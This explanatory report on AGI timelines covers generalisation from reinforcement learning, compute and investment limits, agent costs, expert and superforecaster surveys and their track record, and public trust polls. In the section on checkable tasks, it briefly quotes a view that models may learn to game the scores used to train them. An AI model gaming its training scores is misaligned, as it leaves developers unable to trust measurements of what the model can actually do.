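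Patel replies that AI managed this without the ability Ord says it lacks. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a solved problem is often valuable mainly for the theory it inspires. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many of its components already existed, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have combined them two years earlier to invent it.

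That example partly supports Ord, though. If many clever researchers had the ingredients for two years and failed to combine them, the hard part was knowing which combination to try. AI can try far more combinations than people can, but testing each one properly takes computing power.

Patel suggests testing insight by training a model only on text written before 1700 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity. This seems harsh, since Einstein relied on 19th-century geometry and little text survives from before 1700. A cutoff around 1905 would be fairer. A model that passed would have made the kind of leap Ord and Zahavy have in mind, without having read the answer.

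### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Reinforcement learning has made models excellent at work that a computer can grade. If it does little for other work, AI could write software better than anyone and still be mediocre at running a shop for years. According to 80,000 Hours, which publishes Wiblin's podcast, people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would generalize to messier work, but their enthusiasm faded during 2025.

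Patel is more optimistic. He points out that developers built the first reasoning models to solve high school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many fields. The transformer also began with a narrow purpose, as a better way to translate.

Developers can reuse a training method for new kinds of work, but a model may not carry its skills over from one kind to another. After reinforcement learning worked for mathematics, developers applied it to browsers and spreadsheets, with new practice tasks for each. If every kind of work needs its own practice tasks, models won't get better at running a shop until somebody builds a realistic one for them to practice in. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, argued that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into something a computer can score without the model learning to game the score.

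Patel answers that some scores measure general progress, and his first example is pretraining loss. But pretraining loss would not have shown most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Models got better at hard-to-check work in 2026, including freelance projects and the design of AI evaluations. We would expect this if skills carry over from easily checked work, but developers also used larger models, better data, human ratings and new tools, which could also explain the improvement. Wiblin thinks that outsiders still know almost nothing about how much skills carry over, and that the companies may know more than they publish.

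A developer could test whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improves other kinds of work by giving several copies of one pretrained model different amounts of it. Each copy would then do work that none had practiced, such as running a shop or planning a research project, with the same tools and the same reasoning budget. People would judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. If the quality kept rising with the amount of training, the skills would be carrying over, and scaling up current methods might be enough for AGI. If it leveled off while mathematics scores kept climbing, the skeptics would be right about current methods.

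Outsiders can only watch for less direct signs. Wiblin would revise his views substantially if the real shop and café that Andon Labs has put under AI management became profitable. Both were losing money in July. Profit would show that AI had learned to run a business, but not whether it had learned this from mathematics or from business practice.

### Chips, memory and money

Even if current methods are good enough, developers may run short of computing power. Available computing power has been tripling every year, according to Wiblin, but the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. Better chips make up some of the difference. Manufacturers have also diverted production to AI from phones, games and ordinary computers, but they will run out of production to divert. If AI already uses half the supply of a component, diverting the rest can only double the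 amount AI gets. Wiblin expects AI to be taking a huge fraction of all new chips and memory by 2030, and thinks it reasonable to expect slower progress after that.

A rough calculation suggests the size of the slowdown. Over the past decade, the cost of a given amount of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year. If this reflects better chips, the same level of chip production would provide about 1.4 times as much computing power each year, and making 20% more machines each year would raise that to 1.7 times. A tenfold increase would then take 4.3 years, compared with 2.1 years at the current rate. If better methods account for two-thirds of AI progress and keep coming at the same rate, overall progress would slow by about 17%. The real slowdown would probably be larger, since researchers need computing power to find better methods, but progress would not come close to stopping.

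This limit does not prevent AGI before 2030. But if AGI has not arrived by then, the limit could make the wait longer than expected from today's trends.

Money could run out sooner. Wiblin puts the industry's investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, mostly in equipment that wears out or goes out of date. To earn a good return, the industry would need about $600 billion a year in revenue. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to reach a combined annual revenue rate of just over $200 billion by the end of the year. LeCun warned in June of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He was raising $1 billion for his own competing approach at the time.

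The companies do not seem to be selling their models below the cost of running them. The gross margin on Anthropic's model business rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, although this leaves out research and training. Demand is also strong enough that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December and July. A crash could still happen if revenue stops growing before the data centers have paid for themselves. That would cut off money for new computers, but someone else would probably keep using a bankrupt company's chips, since some AI chips are still in full use six to eight years after they were made.

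### The cost of longer reasoning

Reasoning models cost more to run the more tokens they write, and Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, worries that METR's trend leaves out rising costs. He calculated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, more than a person would, and it failed half the time. If costs keep rising faster than time horizons, AI could become able to do a year-long project long before anyone would pay for it.

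Redwood Research, an AI safety group, used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion. On the tasks each model completed near its 50% horizon, the AI cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and this share did not rise as models improved. Costs have grown because models now do bigger jobs, which also cost more when people do them. Redwood also found that capping the AI's cost at 1/32 of the human cost hardly changed how fast horizons doubled.

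Redwood argues that Ord's method overstates a model's hourly cost. Ord divided the budget a model needs to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. But successes on much longer tasks help raise the horizon, so the budget has to cover those tasks too. For GPT-5, the calculation in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Redwood found that the one-to-two-hour tasks GPT-5 completed had a median cost of $1.29.

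The reply is convincing for METR's tasks, and Wiblin, who had shared Ord's worry, largely dropped it. He adds that the 3% figure allows a one-time gain, because a company could let a model think for roughly 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. The gain might be small, since extra thinking brings diminishing returns.

An AI that costs 3% as much as a person may cost more to check than to run. If a person needs a tenth of the original working time to review the result, the review costs more than three times as much as the AI. The 3% also comes from tasks that an agent either passes or fails. In many real projects, spending a little more gets a slightly better result, and METR (2026) argues that money is then a more natural scale than time for comparing people with agents. It has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The Decoder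 explains that the agent is better value below that budget and the person is better value above it. An agent might therefore be worth paying for in the first week of a research project but not by the third month.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, argue that AI will change the world gradually. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so the term doesn't rule out transformative effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their reasoning that benefits and harms come when people use AI, many steps after a model improves. They also argue that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

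This view is mostly about the use of AI, and it is compatible with AGI arriving soon if AGI is defined by cognitive abilities. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

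However, Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a "fast takeoff", which is a claim about the technology itself. In a note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, Narayanan predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden jump. AI would do whatever people can specify as a task, and people would do the essential work in between, which is hard to formalize. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. His prediction does not rely on agents' present weaknesses in creativity and judgment, which he thinks developers might overcome soon.

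The precedent is persuasive for hospitals and banks, but less so for AI companies, which can reorganize their own research without waiting for customers or regulators. The work between tasks is also part of the job. Managers rarely give a human colleague a full specification, so an AI that always needed one would not meet the stricter definitions of AGI. Under those definitions, Narayanan's human bottleneck would be a sign that AGI had not yet arrived.

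Slow adoption could also hold back AI's abilities. If models have to learn messy jobs from records of agents doing them, the possible data shortage that Tadepalli mentions would last longest in the fields slowest to adopt agents.

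## When do experts and forecasters expect it, and how good is their record?

In spring 2026, the median AI expert on a large forecasting panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In November, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The two forecasts differ partly because new evidence appeared in between, and partly because different people were predicting different things.

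### The expert panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made between April 20 and May 11. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as about 60 superforecasters (people with strong records in past forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

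The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This definition is demanding because AI doesn't meet it if it does even one office job badly. A footnote instead defines the milestone as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't require AI to cover every occupation.

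Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

That assumption makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. Someone who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The chance would be 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and she would reach even odds only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.)

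The question is also about what the panel will agree on, and that agreement may come some years after AGI arrives. An earlier question about the panel's opinion caused confusion. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" expects most of the panel to pick something else. Critics pointed this out, and the institute corrected its report and its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake because the answer is the probability of a majority.

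The panel's next survey was about risks and did not update the AGI date, according to the highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The 2050 figure therefore predates GPT-6 Astra, most of the year's mathematics results and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The experts may have changed their date since, but probably not by much if they are still as cautious. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

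### Tasks or occupations?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in fall 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines will be able to do so in every occupation.

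The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This puzzling gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have had in mind physical work, or when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions were only about what was feasible.

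They most often picked computer and mathematical jobs as the last that AI would automate, but AI has since made some of its fastest progress in that work.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the researchers gave the probability of a milestone by set years, and the other half gave the years by which it would reach set probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of about 2057 and about 2040. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That wide range reflects the researchers' views better than either headline date.

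The expected date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and the subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

Expert opinion has changed surprisingly little over the longer term. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A decade later, LEAP's experts also chose 2050. The definitions differ, but the similarity is still odd given how much AI changed in between. Perhaps the earlier experts foresaw that progress, or perhaps people tend to say "the middle of the century" when they have no good way to estimate.

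### Forecasts of a few years

Metaculus is a website where members of the public make forecasts. Its AGI questions specify the abilities a system must demonstrate, which in some versions include robotics. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasts have shifted from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, which puts AGI around 2030.

Company leaders give similar or earlier dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that forecasters who expect AGI soon, including leaders of top AI companies, estimated it was one to four years away.

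It is often hard to tell whether a forecast has come true, because definitions of AGI differ. If OpenAI's president is right that GPT-6 Astra has reached AGI, the prediction by the company's chief executive came true years before its deadline, but by LEAP's definition it has not come true yet.

Other recent forecasts are about automating AI research. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He also warns that "timelines" can mean the time until a system exists, until it affects the physical world, or until humans can no longer change what happens.

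| Source | What has to arrive | Date of forecast | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence | Published 2016 | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Fall 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Fall 2023 | 2116 |
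| LEAP experts | A majority of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | A system with a list of specified abilities | 2025 | About 2030 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AGI, with no shared definition | By April 2025 | Within five years |
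| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | November 2026 | About 2028 |

Definitions explain some of the differences in the table, especially the late date for occupations, but not why Sentinel's date is so much earlier than LEAP's. Sentinel forecast superhuman AI, which is presumably at least as hard to build as the system in LEAP's definition, one that beats nine out of ten professionals. If Sentinel had used LEAP's definition, its date would probably have been 2028 or earlier, so the two groups disagree about the speed of progress, unless LEAP's experts have changed their minds since May.

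### How the forecasts turned out

Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Muehlhauser (2016) examined earlier forecasts partly because of a common argument that people have repeatedly overhyped AI and are probably doing so again.

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

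The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. A model seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

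Forecasts about programming were also too low. In a survey that closed in December 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump is smaller than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems and the four best earlier models had together solved three.

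In the spring survey, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. METR's 27-hour horizon at 50% success in November implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 6.75 hours. At METR's latest pace, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by about February 2027. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would get there by May, at least two and a half years before the experts' date. (METR used different tasks in November, so this comparison is rough.)

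Economic forecasts were closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies were already at $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. His own median forecast for the AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

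Some groups have forecast AI well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey about six years later and judged the researchers' predictions "just right" overall. The median forecasts for 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were also mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The forecasts were 12.6 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

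A question's exact wording can also determine whether a forecast comes true. In LEAP's survey on risks, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

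### Why they were too slow

LEAP's forecast of 3.4 hours implied much slower growth than METR had recently measured, which roughly explains the error. When the survey opened, METR's best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every 216 days. That is close to METR's long-run estimate of 207 days, but METR had measured a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

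The experts may not have done this calculation, but their answer fits the old trend much better than the new one. Todd made a similar mistake. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends. That was reasonable at the time, but the faster trend continued.

He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points, but when a model's score is low, steady improvement tends to multiply it. A rise from 2% to 4% may therefore represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds the same two points to a score of 10% will predict only 12%.

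Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts have been more accurate since then. Most of the underestimates he lists date from when the faster trend was still new, so they may be weak evidence about forecasts made today.

### Do past misses justify earlier dates?

If forecasters keep missing in the same direction, we should suspect that their method is biased and correct for it, but it is hard to know by how much. The eight-hour horizon looks likely to arrive in roughly a fifth of the time that experts in the LEAP survey expected. If the same were true of AGI, the 24 years between the survey and 2050 would shrink to about five, and AGI would arrive around 2031.

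That is probably too large a correction. The biggest misses were on mathematics, programming and other checkable tasks, where developers can train models most easily. Forecasts about AI's use in the economy were off by months, or hardly at all. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, including much work that is hard to check, so errors on programming tests are a poor guide to how wrong its date is.

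The misses are also less independent than they look. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro rose quickly for much the same reasons as METR's time horizons, so a single failure to expect the faster trend would make a forecaster wrong on all three. LEAP's panelists had also seen the surprises of 2025 before they gave their AGI dates, and may already have adjusted for them.

Even so, some correction seems justified. The experts were still following the old trend in April 2026, well after METR had published the faster one. If they estimated AGI in the same way, 2050 is too late. But this is no reason to move a date already based on the faster trend, such as Sentinel's.

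In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, many people brought their forecast dates for AGI forward at the same time. Mowshowitz thinks they moved in the right direction, but that some went too far and many were reacting late to things the companies had been saying for months. A forecaster who expects to bring her date forward next month already has reason to do it today.

Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people's revisions to their forecasts are so one-sided. He gives the example of Google DeepMind, which he had dismissed as a contender because he believed better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. DeepMind's new Gemini models have since done very well on benchmarks. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up. He takes DeepMind's progress as evidence against a runaway lead, and so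 as a reason to forecast later dates.

### Who is forecasting?

Company leaders have the most obvious reason to give early dates for AGI. One reader of Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* objected that investors and competition almost force them to exaggerate, and that nobody relies on cryptocurrency executives to predict the future of cryptocurrency. But leaders also see unreleased models, and Todd says their recent predictions have been more accurate than those of people with less to gain.

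Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, a prediction made in early 2026 of AGI in one to four years would mean AGI between 2027 and 2038. It may not hold, because a chief executive who promises a product in six months can assign people to finish it, but no executive has that kind of control over AGI.

The researchers in AI Impacts' survey have less reason to exaggerate, but only about 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic vaguely, so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to answer, and that respondents were paid. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond. On average they expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than others did, so more answers from them would have made the overall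 date somewhat earlier. The effects of question wording are a bigger problem than who answered. The respondents know AI well but have no special skill in forecasting, and AI Impacts says their forecasts should be treated as rough estimates.

Superforecasters have that skill, but they earned their records mainly on geopolitical questions, where assuming that things will stay much as they are often works well. That habit may explain why they underestimated how fast AI would progress. Even so, their forecast date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'.

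The 421 people who made forecasts about 2025 for Epoch AI chose to take part, as do Metaculus users. People who follow AI closely enough to volunteer are probably more likely to believe in rapid progress. They are also more likely to have seen the latest results, which may be why they forecast a single year well. A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends much more on whether AI can overcome obstacles that no recent trend shows, such as learning on the job.

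People who follow AI can also be far too confident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. When the question was how AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027, the ranges were so narrow and so different from each other that at most half could be right, whatever the result.

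## How far does the public trust AI, and does it think general AI is near?

Most Americans are wary of AI, though more and more of them use it. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about half of those said they did so every day. Only 16% expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected it to be bad (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

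Pollsters seldom ask people when they expect AGI, so it is harder to tell whether the public thinks it is near. Indirect evidence suggests that the public expects slower progress than experts do. Most Americans also want AI companies to slow down.

### What pollsters mean by trust

Pollsters use the word "trust" for several attitudes, and a person can have one without the others. A shop owner might believe an AI agent's stock count but doubt that the company behind it will keep her sales figures private. She might doubt even more that the government would punish the company if it didn't.

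Americans report low trust in AI-generated information, in the companies that develop AI, and in the government's ability to regulate it. In March, 21% said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults. Six months later, another survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it.

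Many surveys that news reports describe as about trust actually measure general concern or excitement. A bookkeeper who thinks AI does her job perfectly may be very concerned about it for that reason. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Rising concern therefore may not mean that people think AI has become less reliable.

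Trust also depends on the task and on whether a human reviews the AI's work. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of American adults were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. But people were generally open to AI handling medical and administrative tasks if a human reviewed the results. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

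### How wording changes the answer

Two poll questions give very different impressions of how many Americans view AI positively. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. In June 2026, 9% of 3,488 adults were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 34% said more good, nearly four times Pew's share of excited people, and 53% said more harm.

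Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects, but the bigger difference seems to be that Pew offered a middle answer. A third survey, by Gallup and Bentley University, asked about harm and good, as Quinnipiac did, and offered a middle answer, as Pew did. Only 9% chose the positive answer, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026).

People who choose the middle answer, "both", also seem more likely to call AI useful than harmful on balance if they have to pick a side. Nearly four in ten people in the Gallup survey said AI did more harm than good. Quinnipiac's survey offered no middle answer, and its positive share was 25 points higher than Gallup's, while its negative share was only about 15 points higher. This comparison is rough because the surveys took place in different months and only Quinnipiac asked specifically about daily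 life.

Even so, Roser compared five surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, because surveys that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

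The most favorable recent American result is from *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. In early October, 46% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Opinion rarely moves that far in a month, so part of the change is probably noise.

The answer options in a poll also affect how much trust it measures. YouGov (2026) reported that in a February poll for *The Economist*, 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or more. That is well above Quinnipiac's 21%, but trusting AI "a fair amount" is a weaker standard than trusting its information most of the time.

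### How opinion has changed

Pew Research Center has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021, with slightly different wording in the first year. The table shows its published results.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
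| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar to people who had hardly thought about it. Since then the figure has stayed within two points, about the sampling error, while AI models have progressed from writing passable essays to proving famous conjectures.

This stability may be partly due to the question, since someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could be far more worried today and still give the same answer.

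On other questions, opinion of AI worsened in 2026. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. This followed two years of improving attitudes, and young adults' views changed the most (Gallup, 2026). Pew's latest survey, of 5,273 adults in October, found more people worried that AI is moving too fast. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults also drove a rise in concern about AI's effects on education and the environment.

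In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain the difference, since people under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Young adults may be more negative because they have more at stake, with most of their working lives ahead of them.

Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to do this rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Changes in confidence may therefore reflect how people feel about the president more than how they feel about AI.

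### More use, little trust

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest international study of trust in AI. Researchers at the University of Melbourne worked with KPMG, a consulting firm that advises companies on technology, to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than half were unwilling to trust AI (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025, almost two years ago.

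Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 66% of people in the same study said they intentionally used AI regularly. If more than half are unwilling to trust AI and two-thirds use it regularly, at least 16% must do both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. About half also felt they did not understand AI, or when and how it is used.

Use of generative AI has grown quickly since. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2024 and again in mid-2025. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use rose from 18% to 34% between the two surveys.

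People can use AI without trusting it much because most uses, such as asking for a recipe, carry little risk. In Pew's February survey, 42% of adults used AI to search for information, the most common use, while 20% asked it for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. Users can ignore the answers, which may be why some ask a chatbot for medical advice even though many Americans are uncomfortable with AI helping to make a diagnosis.

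People are also more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In the same survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Similarly, 23% expected AI to affect them positively, compared with 16% who expected it to affect society positively.

Few people who distrust AI seem to check what it tells them. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an account of the Reuters Institute's 2026 report, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide. Of the people who used chatbots for news, 44% trusted AI-generated news, and only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources. If both figures describe the same group, at least 52% neither trusted the news nor regularly checked it.

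### Richer and poorer countries

People in Asia and Latin America are on average more positive about AI than people in Europe and North America, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries. Ipsos asked separately whether products and services that use AI make people excited and whether they make them nervous.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
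| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

People in the Asia-Pacific region are slightly more nervous about AI than Europeans but much more excited, so the two regions differ mainly in how much good people expect from AI. Pew's question would not show this, because anyone who is both very excited and very nervous has to choose "equally". Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of people in Britain are nervous and 29% are excited, which is closer to North America than to the rest of Europe.

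Trust in governments varies even more. On average, 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but 81% did in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. Singapore is one of the richest countries, so wealth alone can't explain the pattern. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

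One plausible explanation is economic. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* finds that excitement about AI tends to be highest in countries where people think it will help the economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. New technology may have made workers' families richer in fast-growing economies but closed factories in old industrial towns.

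People in many emerging economies also trust institutions more in general. The public relations firm Edelman (2026) interviewed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries in the autumn of 2025 for its Trust Barometer. China and the United Arab Emirates had the highest scores for overall trust, at 80, followed by India at 74 and Indonesia at 73. High trust in AI in these countries may therefore mostly reflect this general trust, rather than views about AI itself.

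Sampling may exaggerate the difference. Edelman interviews people online, and people with internet access in a poorer country are probably younger, richer and more urban than the rest of the population. The same problem may affect the Melbourne study's finding that people in emerging economies report more AI training and better AI literacy than people in advanced ones. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, so their answers partly measure confidence.

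Trust in AI is higher in emerging economies, but opinion of AI has generally become less favorable. The share of people who think AI has more benefits than drawbacks fell between 2025 and 2026 in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years.

### Who pays for the survey

Companies with an interest in AI pay for some of the largest surveys. Ipsos (2026) published a 21-country survey for Google in January 2026, which reported that AI use was growing, that excitement continued, and that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. But *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, eight in ten Americans said the government should make protecting workers a priority in its approach to AI.

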